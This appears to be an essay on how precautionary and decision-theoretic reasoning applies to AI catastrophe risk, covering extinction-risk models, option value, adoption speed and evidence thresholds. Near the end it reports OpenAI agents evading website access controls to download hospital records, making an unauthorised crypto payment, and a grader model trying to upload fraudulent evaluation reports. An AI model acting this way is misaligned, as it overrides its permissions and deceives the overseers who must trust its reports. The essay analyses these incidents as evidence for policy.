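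The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that it cannot exceed, however rich people become.

Jones shows that society should run the AI until v(c) = g/δ, where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual extinction risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is now roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% annual extinction risk, g/δ is 10, so the AI is worth running until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

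At γ = 1, v(c) rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's v(c) of 6, and society should not start at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and switching between them can change the answer from 40 years to none, so a government cannot use the model to decide what to do. The model does show that very rapid growth is a weak reason to accept extinction risk, unless people keep valuing extra wealth almost without limit.

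A second version of the model requires no estimate of the risk. It calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, assuming that the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. In this version, AI can also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the extreme case, called "infinite consumption", AI immediately makes everyone limitlessly rich.

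| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, but longer lives raise it sixfold. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they are measured in the same units as the loss from extinction. The argument for accepting a large risk is therefore stronger when it is based on medicine rather than growth.

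Discounting the future less can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If lives get longer, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the longer lives of every later generation also count as a benefit of AI.

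The 91.2% figure should not be taken as advice. The model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's own risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the cutoffs. The model also leaves out safety research and the option to delay. If a society could make AI safer by waiting ten years, it would still get most of the medicines, though too late for some patients, so the gain from proceeding today is smaller than the table implies.

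### What society should pay for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) includes safety research, which the earlier model left out. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the earlier model with γ = 2, both risks are too high to accept for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. Jones therefore asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk, assuming that companies will build advanced AI anyway.

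US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. The main calculation assumes a 1% extinction risk over a decade and that spending could remove at most half of it. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if it cares nothing for future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

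Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the chance of extinction. If spending were only a fifth as effective as the main calculation assumes, the best amount would be zero.

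The most recent paper in this series, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), makes the trade between growth and risk look worse. Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot yet do, will hold back growth until developers have automated nearly all of them. Harm could come sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using an AI that excels at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the first model, cutting growth from 10% to 5% while leaving the yearly risk at 1% would change the advice from running the AI to never starting it.

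### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong precautionary principle, defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he called it the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and argued that regulators who cannot assign probabilities to catastrophic risks may do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he developed it into the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments should take special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible.

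Of the three reasons for the 2006 principle, only the difference between risk and uncertainty supports maximin's focus on the worst case. The other two are that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only after they have left office. Both are failures to follow expected value, and a government could correct them by calculating it properly.

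One objection is that Gardiner's conditions make maximin trivial, because everyone would already agree to a precaution that might prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing. Sunstein responds by loosening the condition about gains. A precaution can be worth a substantial sacrifice if the worst case it removes is far worse than anything the precaution itself might cause. This makes the principle useful for AI, where few serious precautions require no sacrifice, but it also makes the principle less simple. Officials have to weigh the sacrifice against the catastrophe, which is hard without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

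Economists also object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, because its followers would give up any gain, however large, to avoid the slightest chance of a worse outcome. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chance is known to be slight. Turning down a fortune because of a one-in-a-billion danger is absurdly timid, but not if the danger could, for all the person knows, be one in three. This reply works under complete ignorance, but most people who study AI risk would rule out at least some of the probabilities in that range, and maximin makes no use of that knowledge.

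The most radical critics take the Bayesian view of probability and conclude that true uncertainty does not exist. Sunstein answers that naming odds does not give people knowledge they lack. Someone forced to bet on whether humanity will still exist in 10,000 years would name a number but might name a different one later the same day, so a regulator has no reason to treat that number like the measured failure rate of a valve.

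### Unknown odds and bad odds

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to give the worst case extra weight. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. Either can be moderate, giving the worst case more weight without ignoring everything else.

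The government in the example could be cautious for either reason. Suppose its experts put the danger somewhere between 1% and 20%. An ambiguity-averse official would use 20% and restrict, because at that probability proceeding scores −120 and restricting scores 14. If better research then narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, the same official would use 5% and let the companies proceed. A risk-avoidant official might instead count the dangerous outcome at twice its probability. This lowers the threshold for restriction from 7.5% to about 3.7%, so that official would restrict even if the probability were firmly established at 5%.

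The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. This is persuasive for AI. People who fear extinction mainly object to how terrible it would be, and few would relax on learning that the chance was exactly 5%. Risk avoidance also changes how a government should defend a precaution, because an official who appeals only to uncertainty implicitly commits to dropping the precaution once the estimates improve.

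### Precaution under partial knowledge

Defenders of precaution have often answered formal objections by saying that the principle is meant for harder cases than the ones its critics analyse. Boyer-Kassem made this reply to Peterson's proof, which assumed that people could compare the likelihood of any two events and the value of any two outcomes. They cannot compare likelihoods under deep uncertainty, or the values of incommensurable outcomes, which no common scale ranks.

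Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this defence is weaker than it seemed. Stewart allows that some likelihoods cannot be compared, and assumes only that people find at least one option acceptable, not that they can rank them all. A contradiction still follows from two rules. The first is the precautionary rule that an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to bring catastrophe, and that neither is ruled out if both are equally likely to bring it. The second is that, all else being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

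Two hypothetical policies each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of a small benefit and a 30% chance of a large one, and the second has those two chances reversed. Both policies are acceptable under the precautionary rule, but only the second is acceptable under the other rule.

Stewart concedes that a defender could avoid this result by using other considerations to break ties. But a further result applies to a version of the principle without the clause about ties, and it relies on a trade-off condition much weaker than the one Boyer-Kassem rejected in Peterson's proof. Anyone who wants to keep that version must also reject the weaker condition, and the difficulty of comparing some outcomes is not enough reason to do so.

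Maximin has a related fault that matters more in practice. Because it ignores likelihood, it gives no reason to fund work that makes a disaster less likely without making it impossible. Most AI safety work, such as better testing and security, is of this kind. Stewart sketches an alternative that allows both trade-offs and precaution, and a usable rule for AI probably needs to allow both too.

### Sudden and accumulating dangers

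So far the government has faced a single decision, but companies release one model after another. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that what the principle recommends depends on how many of these decisions an official considers together. Suppose that each of 100 releases adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who assesses them one at a time will approve them all, because each risk is far below the example's 7.5% threshold and the benefits may be considerable. Yet their combined risk is about 9.5%, which exceeds the threshold. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to assess the releases separately or together.

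The problem is clearest for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks, as opposed to decisive ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a nuclear war, that someone who controls the means could set off deliberately. An accumulative risk builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the armed forces and makes these systems more fragile, until a shock makes them collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, and as long as they could borrow from each other when they ran short, no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules.

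Some people expect a serious accident to persuade governments to act, as accidents at nuclear power stations did. That might work for decisive risks, if the accident is bad enough to change minds but leaves survivors. It is less likely to work for accumulative risks, because a weakening system can absorb shocks until it is close to collapse. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks now stress-test banks, although nobody has yet developed good measures of how vulnerable a society is to AI. She also warns that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims merely as a means.

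Decisive risks can also build up in small steps, since each slightly more capable model may add a little to the chance of a takeover. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to consider the whole series of models, given how they have handled climate change. A legislature could require this by limiting the total risk from all frontier models and counting each release against that limit, as with emissions under a carbon budget. Regulators would then need to estimate how much risk each release adds, and they don't yet have such estimates for the gravest harms.

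## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Expected value and maximin both rank options by what a government knows today. But a government can often delay part of a decision until it knows more, and being able to wait has its own value, which is greatest when one of the options is irreversible.

### The redwood forest

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still log it should the timber turn out to be worth more, but once they log it, they cannot restore it if they later find that the forest was worth more. They should therefore choose logging only if it seems better than preservation by some margin. That margin reflects the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more information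 arrives.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) adopts Fisher's three conditions for option value: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one option must be irreversible. Sunstein uses these conditions to build an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which holds that regulators who face an irreversible loss, and don't know how large or likely it is, should pay something to keep their flexibility. This argument doesn't depend on maximin, because an official who only maximises expected value would also pay for flexibility if the price were low enough.

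"Waiting" can mean delaying a potentially harmful activity or delaying the rules that would limit it. A government that waits to log keeps its forest, but one that waits to regulate greenhouse gases lets them build up for centuries. The judge Richard Posner therefore describes modest early cuts in emissions as buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Postponing an AI model's release preserves the choice of whether to release it, but postponing all rules on AI may remove that choice.

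### What a delay has to find out

In the earlier example, proceeding with an AI system loses 1000 if it is dangerous and brings 100 if it is safe. At a 5% chance of danger, releasing it now is worth 45. The government could instead wait while researchers test the system, but the delay loses 10. The researchers detect a real danger with probability r and never raise a false alarm. If they find a danger, the government cancels the release, and cancelling is worth 0 before subtracting the loss from delay. Waiting is then worth 95 − 50(1 − r) − 10, or 35 + 50r, so it beats releasing now only if r is greater than 0.2.

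The quality of testing that justifies a delay changes with the chance of danger:

| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait and test | When waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 79 + 10r | Never |
| 5% | 45 | 35 + 50r | r above 0.2 |
| 20% | −120 | −130 + 200r | r above 0.65; otherwise cancel |

At 1%, even perfect tests would only break even. At 20%, the system is not worth deploying unless the tests can show it is safe enough, so they have to be much better than at 5%.

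The result also depends on the harm being irreversible. If there were a 5% chance that the system was dangerous, but operators could withdraw it after it had done only 100 of damage, releasing it now would be worth 90. Waiting would be worth at most 85, so no test could justify the delay.

A proposal for delay must therefore explain what researchers will do with the time and how likely they are to find a real danger. The government must also be prepared to act on the results. If it would release the system whatever the tests found, it would lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier research to warn that a decision made in stages is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful choice at the end.

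Research can make a system safer as well as reveal whether it is dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control and to limit the delay to development. The numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. In this scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to the task. Development can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

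Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity. A pause also carries danger, because models already in use can still do harm while work on their successors stops.

### Published weights, dependence and loss of control

"Irreversible" can describe a change that is impossible to undo, is very costly to undo, or closes off later choices. Sunstein points out that everything is irreversible in a trivial sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but a permanent change calls for a special principle only if it is also bad and large enough to matter.

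Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. It also leaves developers with no central point from which to observe how people use or modify the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Developers can look for clues, such as abuse of similar models that they host themselves, but these leave large gaps. A developer that publishes weights therefore cannot withdraw the model later, and will find it harder to learn whether withdrawal would have been wise. A developer that first offers the model through its own servers can still publish the weights later.

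How much choice a developer preserves by withholding a model's weights depends on what other developers do. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, withholding preserves very little. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 shortened any advantage that a single US laboratory could gain by withholding its weights. The time available to learn about a model before its weights are published also varies. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2, while Moonshot published those of Kimi K3 after eleven days of hosted access.

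Undoing infrastructure's dependence on AI is usually difficult, but not impossible. Gans (2024) gives the example of nuclear power in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. Light-water reactors became the standard partly because the US Navy chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors initially cost less to run and were probably safer. Engineers could have switched, but every improvement to the leading design made switching less attractive. Similarly, an electricity company could return from AI to human operators if it still employed some.

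Dependence on AI may become harder to reverse past a certain point. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which reliance on AI erodes people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In the model, individual users value that ability less than society does, so they rely on AI too much, and past a threshold the ability collapses. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists in practice, or where it would be. Still, requiring hospitals and power grids to keep staff who can work without AI would be a fairly inexpensive way to preserve the option of relying on AI less later.

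Loss of control, in the stricter sense, is irreversible in the most important way because people who cannot halt an AI system also cannot correct their later mistakes about it. They lose many future choices at once, so there is a much stronger case for making sacrifices to prevent this than to prevent a failure that engineers could soon repair.

Research can be irreversible even when nobody deploys the result. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes this in its model, on the grounds that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how. Stopping work after researchers publish a dangerous method therefore preserves fewer options than stopping before they publish it.

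### Why gradual adoption can be best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument to a whole economy. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which is called a disaster in the model. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability.

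Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. That loss is the probability that the disaster happens now, multiplied by the probability that the sector cannot switch back (one half in the example) and by what it would then lose. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should switch first. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path.

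If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, the best path takes almost 60 years. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. The model's planner is risk-neutral, so its caution comes entirely from irreversibility and the prospect of learning.

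In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would slow every sector without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which the less dangerous sectors can adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date.

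These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. They require the damage from a disaster to exceed the technology's benefits. If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. According to the paper, faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Because damage in the model depends on how many sectors use the technology, the model describes the risk of depending on AI much better than the risk of losing control of it. A misaligned AI system could escape from a single laboratory even if banks and schools were adopting AI slowly.

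### When people learn only through use

The most directly challenged assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

His model has two periods. Suppose that, with no discounting, full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but also does 100 of damage per period if the technology is harmful. If the chance of harm is 15%, the first period has an expected value of −5. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, which waiting would not, so in the second period society can stop if it is and gain 10 if it isn't. The second period is therefore worth 8.5 on average, which outweighs the expected loss in the first and makes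 immediate adoption worthwhile.

The answer changes if society cannot reverse adoption. With a 15% chance of harm, society should not adopt the technology at all. With a 9% chance, full adoption in the first period is worth 2, and waiting until the second is worth 1. Adopting at about 56% of full scale in the first period, then expanding if no harm appears, is worth 3.6. Gradual adoption can therefore be best even when people learn about harm only by using the technology, but some adoption has to begin immediately.

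Frontier AI partly fits both accounts. Developers can discover some dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but the evaluation gap means they also need evidence from use. Small trials are often a sensible compromise, but they are a poor way to learn about engineered pandemics or loss of control, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both ways of learning and propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company privately learns, and for a wide range of company preferences. A company that scales up more slowly than the limit allows does no harm to society on average, because it keeps open the option to stop.

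The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but not about the technology. To calculate the limit, the regulator must start with a probability that the technology is harmful and know how the evidence will change it, and governments don't have that starting probability for the most serious AI risks.

### When precaution cannot be undone

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, an objection Sunstein raises against his own principle. For AI, the most serious loss is the people who die before it produces treatments that would have saved them.

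Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die each day and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might eventually prevent most of these deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. The calculation leaves out future generations and compares an immediate launch only with never launching.

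When Bostrom's model allows for delay, waiting is often better than launching an advanced AI system immediately. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, and in many versions of the model, a short pause is best once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. If safety progress is very slow, launching sooner is generally better because waiting achieves little.

Deaths during a delay are as irreversible as any others, but their number is limited, and a government can end the delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, counting only people alive today, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Whether a delay would reduce the risk that much depends on the research done that year.

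A country that loses a technical lead can normally regain it with effort, but the loss could become permanent if the new leader used powerful AI to hold everyone else back. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a leader that stopped alone would have perhaps a year to learn something useful.

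Rules can also outlast their purpose. Bostrom warns that a pause presented as a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. The usual remedy is an expiry clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless officials or legislators renew it. Supporters then have to justify keeping the rule, instead of opponents having to win its repeal.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, takes this approach to emergency orders against AI models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government could renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Expiry dates can also limit deregulation. ArcaMax reports that another House bill would override state laws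 that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years.

An expiry clause answers the objection about permanent rules, but it cannot restore a lead or lives lost during the delay. Protection could also lapse while the danger remains. Ninety days may be enough to repair a security flaw but not to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities, so the expiry date should allow time for the research that the delay is meant to make possible.

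## How much evidence should be needed before acting

In 1960, the US Congress banned every colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration later approved an orange dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion, and in 1987 a court struck down the approval. The judges accepted that the risk was trivial, but the law made no exception for trivial risks. Precautionary rules for AI need a minimum level of risk below which they don't apply, because people can imagine countless disasters and no government can guard against them all.

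### Where to set the limit

The lowest standard requires only that harm be possible, which rules out almost nothing. As Manson's "catastrophe principle" illustrates, this standard supports banning AI and prohibiting such a ban equally well.

Most philosophers therefore require a realistic possibility. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with reserving precaution for cases without reliable probabilities, as writers such as Gardiner do. If nobody could say anything about a threat's probability, nobody could call it realistic either. Hopster answers that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. In one invented example, scientists put the chance that an Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18%. That range is too vague for a precise cost–benefit analysis, but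 the threat is clearly likely enough to take seriously.

A stricter standard requires a plausible mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from the activity to the harm with some evidence for each step. This helps because researchers can test each step separately. The fear that 5G phone networks cause serious illness does not meet this standard, since it has no credible scientific basis. But a plausible chain can still be very unlikely to be completed. If a disaster requires five independent steps, each with a 10% chance, its probability is one in 100,000. The standard also misses dangers that nobody understands yet, such as the danger of refrigerator coolants in 1950.

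The last candidate standard is a minimum probability of harm. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, discuss the *de minimis* principle, under which regulators ignore sufficiently improbable risks, such as a lifetime risk below one in a billion. This standard is the clearest when someone can estimate the probability well. Nobody can do that for the gravest AI risks, so a more usable test is whether evidence supports the steps by which the harm would occur.

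Many people also think that less evidence should be needed to act against worse harms. Hopster accepts this only for threats that have already passed the minimum standard. Otherwise, a sufficiently horrible story would justify action with no evidence at all.

Carter and Peterson ask who decides how bad a harm is. An environmental regulator would consider the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon severe, but a construction company would not, so the two would demand different amounts of evidence. Human extinction largely avoids this problem because almost everyone would consider it severe. The problem remains for harms such as concentrated power or lost jobs, because some people gain from them.

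### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Suppose scientists estimate that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that their estimate is right. Multiplying the two numbers lowers the risk to one in 100 billion. Carter and Peterson show that this is absurd, because the less anyone trusts the estimate, the safer the substance looks. Setting separate limits for probability and confidence doesn't work well either, because a tiny drop in confidence could then outweigh a huge drop in probability.

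Hopster replies that multiplying is correct for a fixed worst-case outcome, since weaker evidence for a particular disaster is a reason to take it less seriously. Distinguishing evidence of danger from evidence of safety resolves most of the disagreement, because doubt about the first weakens the case for precaution and doubt about the second strengthens it. In the cancer example, the multiplication leaves out the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong. If the true risk in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is also about one in 1,000.

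An AI company's tests might put the chance of a model escaping the company's control at one in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests were misleading and the real figure is 1%, the overall chance is about one in 2,000. A low estimate is therefore only as reliable as the tests behind it, and those tests are less reliable when the model can distinguish them from real use.

### The burden on people who dismiss the danger

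In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. The philosopher Huw Price objected that the editors had dismissed a warning from leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on the other side. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Dismissing a risk of extinction therefore requires much stronger evidence than investigating it.

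Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was nearer one in 100.

For AI that could threaten human survival, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This limit is hard to apply because it is unclear whether a "flight" corresponds to a model, a release or a year. No existing test could demonstrate a risk that low, so a regulator who required such proof before release would in effect be banning the technology. Price's argument is much more convincing about which dangers deserve investigation than about which technologies to permit.

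### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

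The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it. They also considered a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards:

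| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" covers very different events. The study's financial threshold is $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold. An expert who expected an expensive series of cyberattacks could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

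The results also do not mean that some catastrophe is almost certain. The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the categories overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The percentages are averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, so a worried minority could have raised them considerably.

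The panel may also have been unusually worried about AI. Some participants nominated themselves, and only a fifth of the 826 people the researchers invited through their database and referrals completed the survey. Participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting-tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse event, the deaths of more than 800 million people.

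The study concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. This conclusion is easy to accept if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less so if it is a financial loss that a rich country could absorb. The study also did not examine which safeguards would work, so its results cannot justify any particular law.

### Christiano and the slower forecasts

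Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, gave a far more specific warning in November 2026. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026) and near 50% within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026). According to Wells, he also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover.

Others expect AI to have much smaller effects, and to have them much later. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress could slow, continue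 at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The tournament's forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will improve. Its "superforecasters", generalists chosen for their past accuracy, gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to a later review by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to be less confident in the forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, although predicting AI's mathematical ability is a different task from predicting extinction.

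Events will not settle the argument quickly. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that will barely count against an estimate of 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader version of this point in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using past impacts and well-tested physics, but human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases or theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether they can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

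The unreliability of risk estimates is a strong objection to any measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above, say, 20%, but a weaker objection to precaution in general. The estimates may be too low as well as too high, and a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, even if it never states one.

### What OpenAI's agents did

Direct evidence of how AI systems behave is more useful here than another survey. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later.

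After a government website blocked its request for data, one agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another agent decided that it could use a cryptocurrency wallet because the details were public, and made an unauthorised payment from it. In its later reasoning, it described the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the June payment in September. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

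These cases support several steps in the argument that people could lose control of AI. Agents broke restrictions in real computer systems, sometimes after considering whether they had permission, and their developer did not notice for months. One possible explanation, which Forlini attributes to Yoshua Bengio, is that automated graders rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which would make agents more likely to cheat again. If so, better grading should help, but training would also have produced the gap researchers had long predicted between what developers want and what they reward.

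The later steps have much less support. In the cases Forlini describes, the agents were trying to complete tasks, not to seize power, and none caused anything close to a catastrophe. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six cases involving unreleased models during training and evaluation. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet in those settings. Nineteen cases are also weak evidence of frequency without the total number of runs.

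*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described the agents' behaviour as part of an "unprecedented threat". The incidents are good evidence that developers' control fails in small ways, but they cannot show how likely a large failure is.

### Whether AI catastrophe passes

Engineered pandemics pass the mechanism test, because several companies could not rule out that their models would help a novice build a weapon. Loss of control passes the test more clearly than it did before the 2026 incidents. Gradual erosion of human influence is harder to judge, because the case that it is a risk is still mostly theoretical.

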